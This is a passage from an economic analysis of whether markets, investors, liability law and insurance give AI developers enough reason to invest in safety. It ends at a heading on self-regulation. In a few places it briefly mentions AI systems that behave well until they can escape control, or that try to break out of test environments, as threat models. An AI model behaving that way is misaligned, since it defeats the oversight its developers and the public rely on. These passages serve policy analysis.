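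Finally, developers have to see the danger in time to respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that they know the safe level and can stop there. In the model of release timing, they can withdraw an unsafe product after its first failure. These assumptions are reasonable for many faults in chatbots and for some break-ins by AI agents, which companies can detect and repair. They are much less reasonable for a system that behaves well until it can escape control, because developers may have no chance to respond after its first visible failure.

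The pauses of 2026 support only part of the theory. OpenAI's September pause shows that a visible danger can slow a developer down even while its rivals continue. But it is not evidence of pacing in these models' sense, because OpenAI did not make its pause conditional on what its rivals did.

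## Whether customers and investors reward safer AI

A developer may also spend on safety because its customers will pay for it, whatever its rivals do. Suppose a bank uses a model to answer account holders' questions, and the model's mistakes cost the bank $2 million a year in refunds and complaints. A model that made half as many mistakes would be worth up to $1 million a year more to the bank. If 200 companies are in the same position and the developer collects half their gain, the safer model brings in up to an extra $100 million a year.

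This works only if the bank bears the cost of the mistakes itself, can tell which model makes fewer of them before it signs a contract, and can leave a supplier whose model gets worse.

### Business customers

In Tsoy's supply-chain model, business customers do bear the cost. They could be competing travel agencies, for example, that use the provider's language model as a chatbot. The chatbot saves each agency money but sometimes causes trouble, for instance by giving a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency then loses reputation or pays a fine. The provider decides first how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee, adds training of its own and competes for travellers. An agency's cost per sale is

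c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the cost of the accidents that training can prevent. The provider trains on n examples and the agency on k. The parameter β measures how quickly accidents fall with more training. ρ is below 1 because the provider's general examples suit an agency's work less well than the agency's own examples do.

The agencies spend more on safety than is best for the industry's profit because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from the others, so part of its gain is their loss. With five agencies, very similar services (0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, each agency's safety training is 1.9 times the level that is best for the industry's profit and 9% above the level that is best for profits and travellers' benefits combined. If the services are less alike, at 0.5, safety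 training is about 3% below the level that is best for both combined.

The provider has the opposite problem, because its work helps all five agencies but it has to bargain for its share of the gain. If it charges a flat subscription, has half the bargaining power and ρ is 0.5, it uses only a quarter as many safety examples as would be best for the industry. If it charges by the token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes), it uses only an eighth as many. A charge per token raises the cost of every sale, so an agency bargains harder because it loses customers as well as paying the fee.

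As long as the agencies do some training themselves, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out. The shortfall wastes money, since five companies pay for work that one could have done once, but it doesn't make the chatbots more dangerous. This is plausible for rude replies and bad legal advice, but much less so for a model that tries to break out of its test environment, because a travel agency has no way to correct that behavior.

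Tsoy also finds that competition between providers would lower the fees without changing the amount of safety training. Moving existing accident costs from the agencies to the provider would not change it either, because the provider would add them to its fees. But the model excludes catastrophic risk. It covers only smaller errors that become less common at a predictable rate as training increases, and it assumes that the agencies know how much safety training the provider has done.

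### What users say they would pay

The best evidence on consumers concerns privacy. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each made six choices between two hypothetical subscriptions that differed in price and in how the company handled conversations. Their choices imply they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, they would pay $15.24 to avoid human reviewers.

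These are substantial sums for a monthly subscription, but nobody had to pay them. More than 80% of the users were concerned about how companies used their data, yet only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained on their conversations. Those who did know used more privacy tools, and knowing made about twice as much difference as an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. Many users may therefore want protection but not know enough to choose it.

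In the survey by Zou, who works at the company Profound, 59% of users who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT trusted Claude more. But ChatGPT was the main assistant of 58% of all users and Claude of only 7%, so trust does not determine market share. Difficulty switching doesn't seem to be the main reason for this gap, since four in five users had tried a second assistant and 43% used different assistants for different tasks.

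Trust may matter more for whether people pay for AI than for how much they pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want AI agents to do for them, found that each extra unit of trust in AI was associated with about 50% higher odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee. Among those willing to pay, trust was not significantly related to how much they would pay. If the same holds for trust in a particular developer, a good safety record would bring it more subscribers rather than a higher price.

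A better experiment would use real money. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalized assistants, asked people to bid for weekly subscriptions to several models. The researchers then picked one model at random and sold access at cost to anyone who had bid at least that much. A bid did not affect the price, so people had no reason to understate or exaggerate what a model was worth to them. The same method could measure demand for safety directly by offering two models that differed only in safety, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

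There also seems to be no good study of whether developers lose users or revenue after a publicized failure. Comparing sales before and after would show little, because the market is growing quickly and developers often release new models within weeks of an incident. A convincing study would have to compare customers exposed to the failure with similar customers who were not.

### When buyers cannot tell which model is safer

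The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how a market can fail when only sellers know the quality of what they sell. Buyers who can't tell a good used car from a bad one (a "lemon") offer the price of an average car. Some owners of good cars find this price too low and keep their cars. The average quality falls, buyers lower their offers, and more good cars leave the market.

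AI developers can choose how safe to make their products, and they have a reason to spend less on safety if customers can't tell the difference. Suppose a carefully made assistant is worth $100 a month to a business and costs $70 to provide, while a careless one is worth $60 and costs $50. If businesses can't tell them apart, both sell for the same price, and a developer saves $20 per customer by being careless. Once every developer does this, businesses will pay no more than $60. Each subscription then creates $10 of value a month instead of $30.

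Customers can discover common faults through experience. A business that checks its AI assistant's work will soon notice if one answer in 20 is wrong. But it can't learn about rare disasters this way. In the earlier invented example, testing cut the chance of a serious accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. Customers would see no serious accidents 99.8% of the time with the tested model and 99% of the time with the untested one.

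A developer can partly solve the problem by promising to pay for its customers' losses, since the promise costs less if the product is safe. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, report that AI providers have offered business customers unlimited indemnities to keep up sales. This suggests some customers demand protection, but even an unlimited indemnity covers only the losses named in the contract.

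Tomei and colleagues want outside auditors, large buyers, investors and insurers to check AI systems, using information that developers disclose in a standard form. In the example with the two assistants, an audit that let buyers identify the careful one would be worth having if it cost less than $20 per customer a month. An imperfect audit could still deter carelessness. If an assistant that passes sells for $100 and one that fails sells for $60, developers earn more by being careful once the audit catches more than half of the careless ones.

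They give the video-call company Zoom as an example. During the pandemic, critics found weaknesses in its encryption. Zoom hired two security firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, to examine its software, and introduced end-to-end encryption. The case fits Akerlof's argument, but the critics had already exposed the weaknesses, and Zoom's own users faced much of the danger.

Public ratings would be cheaper for customers than separate audits, but they depend on honest test results. Tomei and colleagues cite research listing 43 questionable practices that fall short of misconduct but make AI systems look more capable than they are. A developer could use similar methods to make a model look safer, for example by reporting only the tests it did well on. An auditor would also have a reason to be lenient if developers chose and paid it.

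Procurement rules avoid some of these difficulties because a large buyer can demand proof before it signs a contract. The American military, with an annual budget of $916 billion, already requires suppliers to meet cybersecurity standards and checks that they do. In the first invented example, further testing would have lowered the developer's profit by $118 million. The testing would be worthwhile if government contracts open only to tested models brought in more profit than that. The developer would then probably sell the tested model to everyone else too, unless it kept a separate version for the government.

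However, such rules are expensive to comply with and can exclude small suppliers. A government can also use its purchasing power to ask for fewer restrictions, as it might for military work. In January 2025, Tomei and colleagues wrote that procurement standards for AI were still developing. There is apparently no reliable public count of how many companies require safety tests before they buy, or evidence that such requirements have changed how developers build frontier models.

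### What investors react to

Investors value safety to the extent that failures would reduce their returns. Tomei and colleagues express the value of an investment as

value = E − λσ

where E is the expected return, σ is how widely the return could vary and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. They point out that poor information can push λ either way. If E is 100 and σ is 40, an investor with a λ of 1 values the investment at 60. Nervousness about unknown risks could raise λ to 1.65 and lower the value to 34, while excitement about AI could cut λ to 0.61 and raise it to 76. Better disclosure would correct both mistakes. But E normally includes only the investor's own returns, so even a perfectly informed investor would leave out harm to other people.

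Investors' reactions are usually measured with an event study, which compares the change in a company's share price after some news with the change expected from the rest of the market's movements. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Brattle, warns that news about one company's AI can also move other companies' shares. If a developer's shares fall 5% after an accident and its rivals' shares rise 1% because investors expect them to win its customers, a comparison with the rivals puts the loss at 6%. If the rivals' shares instead fall 3% because investors expect new rules for everyone, the comparison puts the loss at 2%.

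Jiang and colleagues found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk (cited in Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, *Whose Risks Count?*, 2026). Investors may have allowed for the risk in advance, so a small fall after an incident doesn't prove that they were indifferent. Share-price studies also can't cover privately held developers, which included OpenAI and Anthropic during the period that *Whose Risks Count?* examined.

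The 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico shows that investors can react strongly to harm to outsiders. BP's market value fell by $105 billion, or 55%, and the company paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and settlements. Tomei and colleagues credit investor pressure with improving BP's safety afterwards. But investors had a financial reason to care about the polluted coast, because the law could make BP pay for the damage.

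Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, have to disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of the warnings were generic or gave few details of what the company was doing about the risk.

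Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether such warnings cover the harms that actually happen. They collected reports of 9,001 AI incidents since 2016 and found 1,901 for which a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. They checked whether the company had disclosed the type of risk involved in the incident. Language models did most of the sorting, and their results closely matched a human's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

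| Type of harm | Incidents whose risk type the company disclosed neither before nor after |
|---|---|
| System failures, such as false information and security flaws | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 42% |
| Privacy, discrimination, toxic content, employment and unsafe use | 55–64% |
| Disinformation and surveillance, damage to public information, concentration of power | 98% |

Disclosure has improved for most types of incident. The share of all incidents that company disclosures did not cover fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For the harms in the last row, the share was still 96% in the period since 2024. Even when companies disclosed AI safety failures, they usually described only the harm to themselves, such as lawsuits and lost sales.

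A company that doesn't disclose an incident hasn't necessarily broken the law, and the incident may still have cost it money. Materiality depends on the size of the company, so an accident that would ruin a small firm may not matter to investors in Alphabet. A private developer that lists its shares in the United States would have to describe its risks in its prospectus, but the same test of materiality would apply.

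### When the victim is not the customer

Better information helps most when the person who receives it also bears the harm. In Tsoy's model, the safety level the agencies choose depends on their own preventable losses, b, but not on anyone else's losses. If outsiders suffered nine times as much preventable harm as the same five agencies, the best level of safety training for society would be 2.7 times the level the agencies choose, even though they know exactly how safe the AI model is.

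Information about safety can also lead some buyers to choose less safe models. A fraudster could use a safety rating to find the model least likely to refuse him. An honest customer who is tired of refusals might choose the same model, because he gets the convenience while other people bear most of the added risk.

Still, publicity sometimes protects people who are not customers. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial reports. They also mention AI companies whose systems had different error rates for different groups of people, and which reduced those differences after an independent audit published them. In both cases the harm was measurable and the company responsible was known.

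Uber suspended its self-driving car tests within nine days of one of its cars hitting and killing a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) contrasts self-driving car companies, which regulators and the public can identify, with the anonymous users who make deepfakes. It also shows that news coverage can be a poor guide to danger. After the self-driving company Cruise had to suspend its service in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero, but news coverage of its incidents rose.

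These improvements are hard to credit to customers or investors alone. Cruise and Uber also needed permission to use public roads, and Allmendinger and colleagues attribute several companies' safety changes after AI incidents to regulators, courts or the press. Reputation also does little to prevent a catastrophe if no smaller accidents come first to warn people.

Some investors bear part of the harm to outsiders because they own shares in almost every listed company. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of each one, including the developer in the first invented example. Further testing would lower the developer's profit by $118 million but save outsiders $720 million in expected losses. If half of that saving went to other listed companies, the fund would gain $3.6 million through its shares in them and lose $1.2 million on its shares in the developer, so it should vote for the testing. But shareholders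 like this fund can influence the decision only if the developer is publicly traded and their shares carry enough votes. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders' share of the votes is far larger than their share of the company.

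## Liability and insurance as a price on harm

Tort law, which lets people sue over injuries that others cause them, can put the same kind of pressure on an AI developer that BP faced after its oil spill. The prospect of a lawsuit gives the developer a reason to take care before any harm happens. If developers paid for all the harm they caused, that harm would become a private cost, like wages or chips.

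Courts mostly apply one of two rules. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under a formula the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. In the first invented example, $150 million of testing would have saved outsiders $720 million in expected losses, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent. Under strict liability, the company pays for an accident even if it took reasonable care.

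Strict liability and negligence both give the developer a reason to test. After testing, a 1 in 500 chance of an accident remains, so outsiders still face an expected loss of $180 million. The developer pays for that loss under strict liability but not under negligence, so under negligence it could profit from releasing a carefully tested model that does more harm than good. But strict liability can make a developer too cautious if its customers keep most of the benefit, as Choi and colleagues' condition implies.

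### Why victims often go unpaid

A developer pays for harm only after someone notices it and traces it to that developer. Hugging Face could not do this by itself in July, and a person who loses money to an AI-written scam may never learn which model wrote it.

The victim must then prove that the model caused the harm. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, alleging that ChatGPT was defective and that the company had failed to warn them of known dangers. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It said that Raine had first had suicidal thoughts years before he used the chatbot, and that he had broken its terms of service (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). A jury that accepted either argument might award little or nothing, even if it thought the chatbot should have been safer.

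Misuse is a stronger defence for a company when a criminal uses its model to hurt somebody else. The criminal is the obvious person to sue, but he may have no money or be impossible to find. Courts are more willing to hold the company liable as well if it could have foreseen the crime.

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, also protects websites from most liability for what their users post. A Moody's report cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* suggests that this protection may be less useful to AI companies because they contribute materially to what their models write.

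These obstacles multiply because a victim must overcome all of them. Suppose that victims identify the developer in 60% of cases, prove causation in half of those, and overcome every other defence in 80% of the cases that remain. The developer then pays for 24% of the harm it causes. Courts could restore the full incentive by roughly quadrupling the damages in successful cases. This is a traditional argument for punitive damages, which exceed the victim's own loss. But courts would need to know the odds of success, which vary with the type of harm. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that misinformation was the dominant type of AI incident, whereas lawsuits concentrated on intellectual property. One likely reason is that a publisher can show which works a company copied, while the victims of misinformation are scattered and often unaware of it.

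### Harms larger than the company

Even perfect courts can't collect more than a company owns. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer worth $800 billion has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the developer can lose at most $800 billion, so its expected payment is at most $8 billion. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth $25 billion to society but at most $4 billion to the developer's shareholders.

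In general, the expected payment is at most

p × min(H, A)

where p is the chance of the accident, H is the harm and A is what the company is worth. The table shows the largest share of the harm that companies of three sizes could pay.

| Harm | Company worth $6 billion | Company worth $800 billion | Company worth $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $20 billion | 30% | 100% | 100% |
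| $500 billion | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |
| $5 trillion | 0.12% | 16% | 40% |
| $50 trillion | 0.012% | 1.6% | 4% |

Victims would probably receive less than this. Most of a developer's market value comes from expected future profit, which a terrible accident would reduce just as the claims arrived. Victims could also have to share a bankrupt developer's assets with other creditors, such as suppliers with unpaid contracts. Common Dreams' opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* says that Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it under terms it cannot cancel.

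The article makes a broader objection to relying on lawsuits. Company law limits shareholders' losses to what they invested, on the assumption that somebody can pay for the harm afterwards, but nobody can pay for an existential catastrophe.

### Is a lack of money the main problem?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concluded instead that the largest developers could clearly pay a sudden liability of $20 billion without going bankrupt. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not pay. OpenAI was harder to classify, because it was losing billions of dollars a year and would have needed its investors to supply the money.

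The figures for startups are already out of date, since Trout valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* mentions a report that the company might go public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Growth on that scale strengthens Trout's conclusion about a $20 billion claim.

Trout therefore gives more weight to other causes of inadequate care. Developers are racing for market share. They have to pay for safety research in advance, and rivals share the benefits. A disaster at one developer would damage the reputation of all of them, but each considers only the damage to itself. Founders may also be overconfident. A founder who believes the chance of an accident is 0.1% when it is really 1% will underestimate the expected liability by a factor of ten, however rich the company is.

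The evidence for this ranking is fairly thin. Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. Trout also expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, but this is an intuition. The article does not try to measure any of the distortions.

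The two views mostly concern different sizes of harm. Large developers can pay for harms of up to a few tens of billions of dollars, and in that range Trout's explanations are more useful. Small developers become judgment-proof at a few billion dollars or less. Above roughly $1 trillion, even large developers can't pay in full. In the $5 trillion example, the limit on assets removes 84% of the incentive even if no founder is overconfident.

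Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most insurance any company can buy, though accidents can cause more harm than that. For the largest harms, that much insurance would barely change the expected payment. It would raise the $800 billion company's expected payment from $8 billion to $8.2 billion, out of an expected harm of $50 billion.

### When rules work better than lawsuits

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Two of his four criteria usually favour liability. A company tends to know more than a regulator about its own risks and precautions, so it makes sense to let the company choose its precautions and charge it for the harm it causes. Lawsuits also cost money mainly when somebody has been hurt, while inspectors must be paid every year. The other two criteria favour regulation, which works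 better when a company could not pay for the harm or would probably avoid being sued. Shavell thought society usually needs both, since neither works perfectly alone.

All four criteria favour liability when a chatbot gives a business's customers the wrong price. The harm is easy to trace, and the companies involved can pay for it and know more about the product than any official does. The case for licensing or testing before release is much stronger for an AI-assisted biological attack, because the harm might exceed any developer's assets and investigators might never identify the model. The developer also has less of an advantage in knowledge, because its own engineers can't predict everything the model might do.

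Break-ins by AI agents fall between these cases. Most developers could pay for the damage, but victims need records showing whose agents were responsible. Requiring developers to keep such records would make lawsuits more effective.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for AI accidents that are small enough to compensate but reveal a risk of something much worse. Nobody can collect damages after the worst disasters, so courts would collect some of the money earlier by making the developer pay for that larger risk, even if the developer had not been malicious or reckless. Weil would also apply strict liability to advanced AI and require developers to carry insurance.

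In the $5 trillion example, the developer expects to pay $8 billion of the $50 billion in expected harm, leaving $42 billion uncovered. Suppose the same flaw has a 10% chance of first causing a small accident that leads to a lawsuit. If the court then awarded $420 billion, the expected award would be $42 billion, and the developer would face the full cost of its risk. It could just about afford to pay. If the chance of a small accident were below about 5%, the necessary award would exceed $800 billion, which is again more than the developer could pay.

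A court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. An estimate ten times too high could bankrupt a useful company, and one ten times too low would remove most of the incentive to reduce the risk. Regulators face the same difficulty when they decide how much testing to demand, but they can revise a rule more easily than a court can reverse a bankruptcy.

American constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said it would accept few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation. If the small accident cost its victim $10 million, the award in the example would be 42,000 times the compensation. In 2007 the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people outside the case.

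Developers could respond by hiding small accidents, settling quietly, or training a model to avoid the visible failure without removing its cause. A system that behaves well until it can escape control would cause no earlier accident for a court to penalize. The proposal is best suited to dangers that produce frequent warnings, and those are also the dangers developers can most easily learn about without a court.

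### American law in late 2026

Plaintiffs mostly rely on laws that predate frontier AI. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, argued in an opinion article that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already apply to AI companies. She noted that several judges have let such lawsuits past the initial stage. At that stage, a judge usually decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim.

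Liability for harm from an AI system depends heavily on whether the system counts as a product. If it does, a victim can sue under product liability law over a defective design or a missing warning. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of a 14-year-old user. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide the case. No appeals court seems to have ruled on whether AI systems are products.

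Another case involves harm to both a user and an outsider. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. Separate lawsuits on behalf of the two estates accuse OpenAI of contributing to the deaths. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the company argued that the suit for Soelberg's estate duplicated the one for Adams's. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let the Soelberg suit continue, partly because ChatGPT might have caused one death and not the other. He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

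IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three more suits from October, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two over alleged psychosis, with claims that include product liability, negligence and invasion of privacy. Businesses are suing too. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar company, is suing Google for more than $110 million because an AI summary in its search results falsely said that a state attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River says it lost $25 million in sales in 2024.

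State governments can sue over harms spread across many people who would never sue individually. The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October accuse it of misleading consumers and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026) says they want damages, penalties and a ban on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. The ban would work more like a regulation than a price. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* notes that the states still have to prove their allegations.

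Senate bills from 2025 proposed both more liability for AI developers and less. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court, while the RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI if the developers disclosed how their models work. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, from October 2026, predicted that none of the competing proposals in Congress would advance soon. It also reported that some people in the industry oppose a liability shield because they think the threat of lawsuits makes developers manage their risks properly.

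The federal government has begun to use its existing powers. A senior official at the FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. According to CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, the agency also planned to seek information from METR. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November it had announced no formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

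Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test and the agents then hack somebody. If courts agreed, a developer could not avoid liability by arguing that its agents had acted on their own. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can order the company to change its practices and seek penalties if the company disobeys, so the investigation may affect how developers behave without making them pay for past harm.

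### How an insurer can make a company safer

Insurance lets a company pay a known amount now instead of facing the uncertain cost of a future lawsuit. The insurer estimates how likely a claim is and how large it would be, then charges a premium that covers the expected claims, its expenses and a profit. It may require precautions before selling a policy, such as limiting what an AI agent can access. It can also monitor the customer and raise the premium if the risk grows. The customer usually pays the first part of any loss, called the deductible. After an accident, the insurer can investigate and refuse to pay if the customer broke the policy's conditions.

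Insurers need these tools because a company with insurance has less reason to be careful, a problem called moral hazard. Suppose that an accident would cost outsiders $20 billion and has a 1% chance of happening. A precaution that costs $50 million would halve the chance, preventing $100 million of expected harm. If the policy covers the whole loss, the developer saves these amounts by taking the precaution:

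| $ million | Startup worth $6 billion | Developer worth $800 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 30 | 100 |
| Insurance at a fixed premium | 0 | 0 |
| Insurance with a premium that reflects precautions | 100 | 100 |

Without insurance, only the large developer takes the precaution. With insurance at a fixed premium, neither company does, so the insurer pools the risk but makes the large developer more dangerous. If the insurer checks for the precaution and cuts the premium by $100 million for companies that take it, both do. The startup would not buy such a policy voluntarily, because the full premium is at least $200 million and its own expected loss is only $60 million. This is the usual argument for compulsory insurance.

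For the large developer, even the best insurance policy is no better than having none, unless it corrects another mistake. For example, if the founder thinks the chance of an accident is 0.1%, he expects the precaution to save only $10 million and refuses to pay for it. A $100 million discount on the premium could change his mind. An insurer that covers several developers could also fund safety research that none of them would fund alone.

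Insurers have sometimes done this in other industries. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* cites American car insurers, who fund an institute that rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Most of those pedestrians had no part in buying or selling the car, but the insurers pay when a driver hits one. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, describe a Philadelphia fire insurer, founded in 1752, that encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. When Texas required oil and gas producers to post bonds, which work much like compulsory insurance, environmental damage fell, according to research by the economist Judson Boomhower that Trout cites.

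Other insurers have done little for safety. Trout's article mentions some that charged too little to win customers, and others that encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information. A strict insurer can lose business to a lax one, because the customer saves money now and the missing precautions may not matter for years. Insurance is therefore more likely to reduce risk if the insurer has enough of its own money at stake and can observe precautions, adjust the premium for them and keep customers from leaving for a laxer competitor.

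### What insurers exclude

Developers already carry ordinary business insurance, which brokers expect to cover most of the small AI accidents that have happened so far. It is much less useful for catastrophes. Trout notes that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and that they limit the payment for each claim.

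Specialist cover for AI is small. Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re, one of the world's largest insurers of other insurers, sells a policy for AI errors with a limit of $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

Insurers are cautious partly because many AI losses could happen at once. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. If their accidents are independent, an insurer can expect to pay about $100 million and will rarely pay more than $200 million. If all 1,000 use the same model and its failure would hit them together, the average is still $100 million, but each year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. AI Central quotes Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who said that insurers could absorb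 a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company but worried about correlated losses of this kind.

Many insurers are therefore preparing to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes cover for both bodily injury and harms such as defamation, and another removes only the latter. *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, from the law firm Hunton, cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed across 49 states by mid-2026. Insurers do not necessarily use the exclusions they file. AIG, for example, told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to do so.

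According to Aon, more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is "silent", meaning the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. Hunton found that some policies written specifically for AI cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude any system the customer cannot explain. That exclusion could apply to most frontier models.

When insurers exclude AI from their policies, a solvent company has to pay for its own AI accidents and may become more careful. But a small company may be unable to pay its victims, and an insurer that excludes AI has no reason to study how to make it safer.

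### An insurer owned by the developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, for frontier developers. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. The paper argues that ordinary lawsuits can't do this, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements that lawyers write rather than in expert investigations.

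All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI and which Kvist and Dattani helped found. A rule that made developers buy more insurance could enlarge its market. Trout (2026) disclosed the connection in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* and said that AIUC did not pay for the underlying research, which was finished before the move to the company. This financial interest doesn't refute the argument, but it is a reason to want evidence from people who don't sell insurance.

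Trout (2025) argues that an ordinary insurance market would not be enough, and favours a single specialist insurer, preferably a mutual, that covers a few major developers for catastrophes only. With no competitor to undercut it, this insurer could insist on precautions and recover the cost of its research. Trout expects the government would have to require developers to join. The requirement would also bar a developer from insuring itself through an insurer it alone owns, because that insurer would have no reason to be stricter than its owner.

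Sharing losses gives rivals a reason to watch each other. Benjamin Gil Friedman has proposed a related scheme in which the other frontier developers pay whatever a bankrupt one cannot. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that this would make more money available to victims and weaken the race between developers. Suppose five developers are worth $1 trillion each and one causes $5 trillion of damage. Together, they could on paper pay for all of it. The reckless developer can still lose only its own $1 trillion, but its four rivals could lose $4 trillion between them, so they would want to inspect its work. The scheme makes that developer safer only if the rivals can see what it is doing and penalize it.

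That could be difficult. Developers guard their methods, and each would suspect the others of using safety inspections to learn its secrets or slow its work. Members might also agree on lenient standards that suit all of them, or on expensive ones that keep out newcomers. And after a catastrophe the whole industry would probably lose value, so the $5 trillion might not be available.

### The nuclear precedent

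*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of protection: compulsory private insurance for each frontier developer, an industry pool for recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and government-backed cover for the largest disasters. The proposal draws partly on the Price-Anderson Act, which has governed liability for American nuclear accidents since 1957.

Under that law, the operator of a large reactor carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $160 million for each of its reactors, wherever the accident happened. The two layers come to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress decides whether to provide more. For a serious enough accident, operators also give up some of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

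The shared layer gives each operator a financial interest in the others' safety, much as the proposed mutual would. But the cap leaves the largest losses with the public. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, or about $190 billion, almost 12 times the American limit. Nuclear plants have also had licences and government inspectors throughout, so their safety record isn't due to insurance alone.

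A similar cap could weaken frontier developers' incentives. In the $5 trillion example, the developer's own expected payment is up to $8 billion. With liability capped at $16 billion, the expected payment would be at most $160 million, even if the developer had to pay the full $16 billion. Victims of accidents below the cap might be paid faster and more reliably, but the developer would have one-fiftieth of its previous financial incentive to prevent the largest accident. Trout suggests the government could charge developers a risk-based premium for disasters that private insurers won't cover. To give the developer the right incentive, the premium would have to reflect the full expected harm, not just the capped liability.

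## Self-regulation by AI companies

In self-regulation, companies set and enforce rules for themselves, either individually or through an industry body. An insurer owned by AI developers would be one form of this. AI companies have tried other forms since 2023, including written safety policies and joint pledges at the White House. Whether such rules change a company's behavior depends on what it would lose by breaking them.

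### Why companies would police each other

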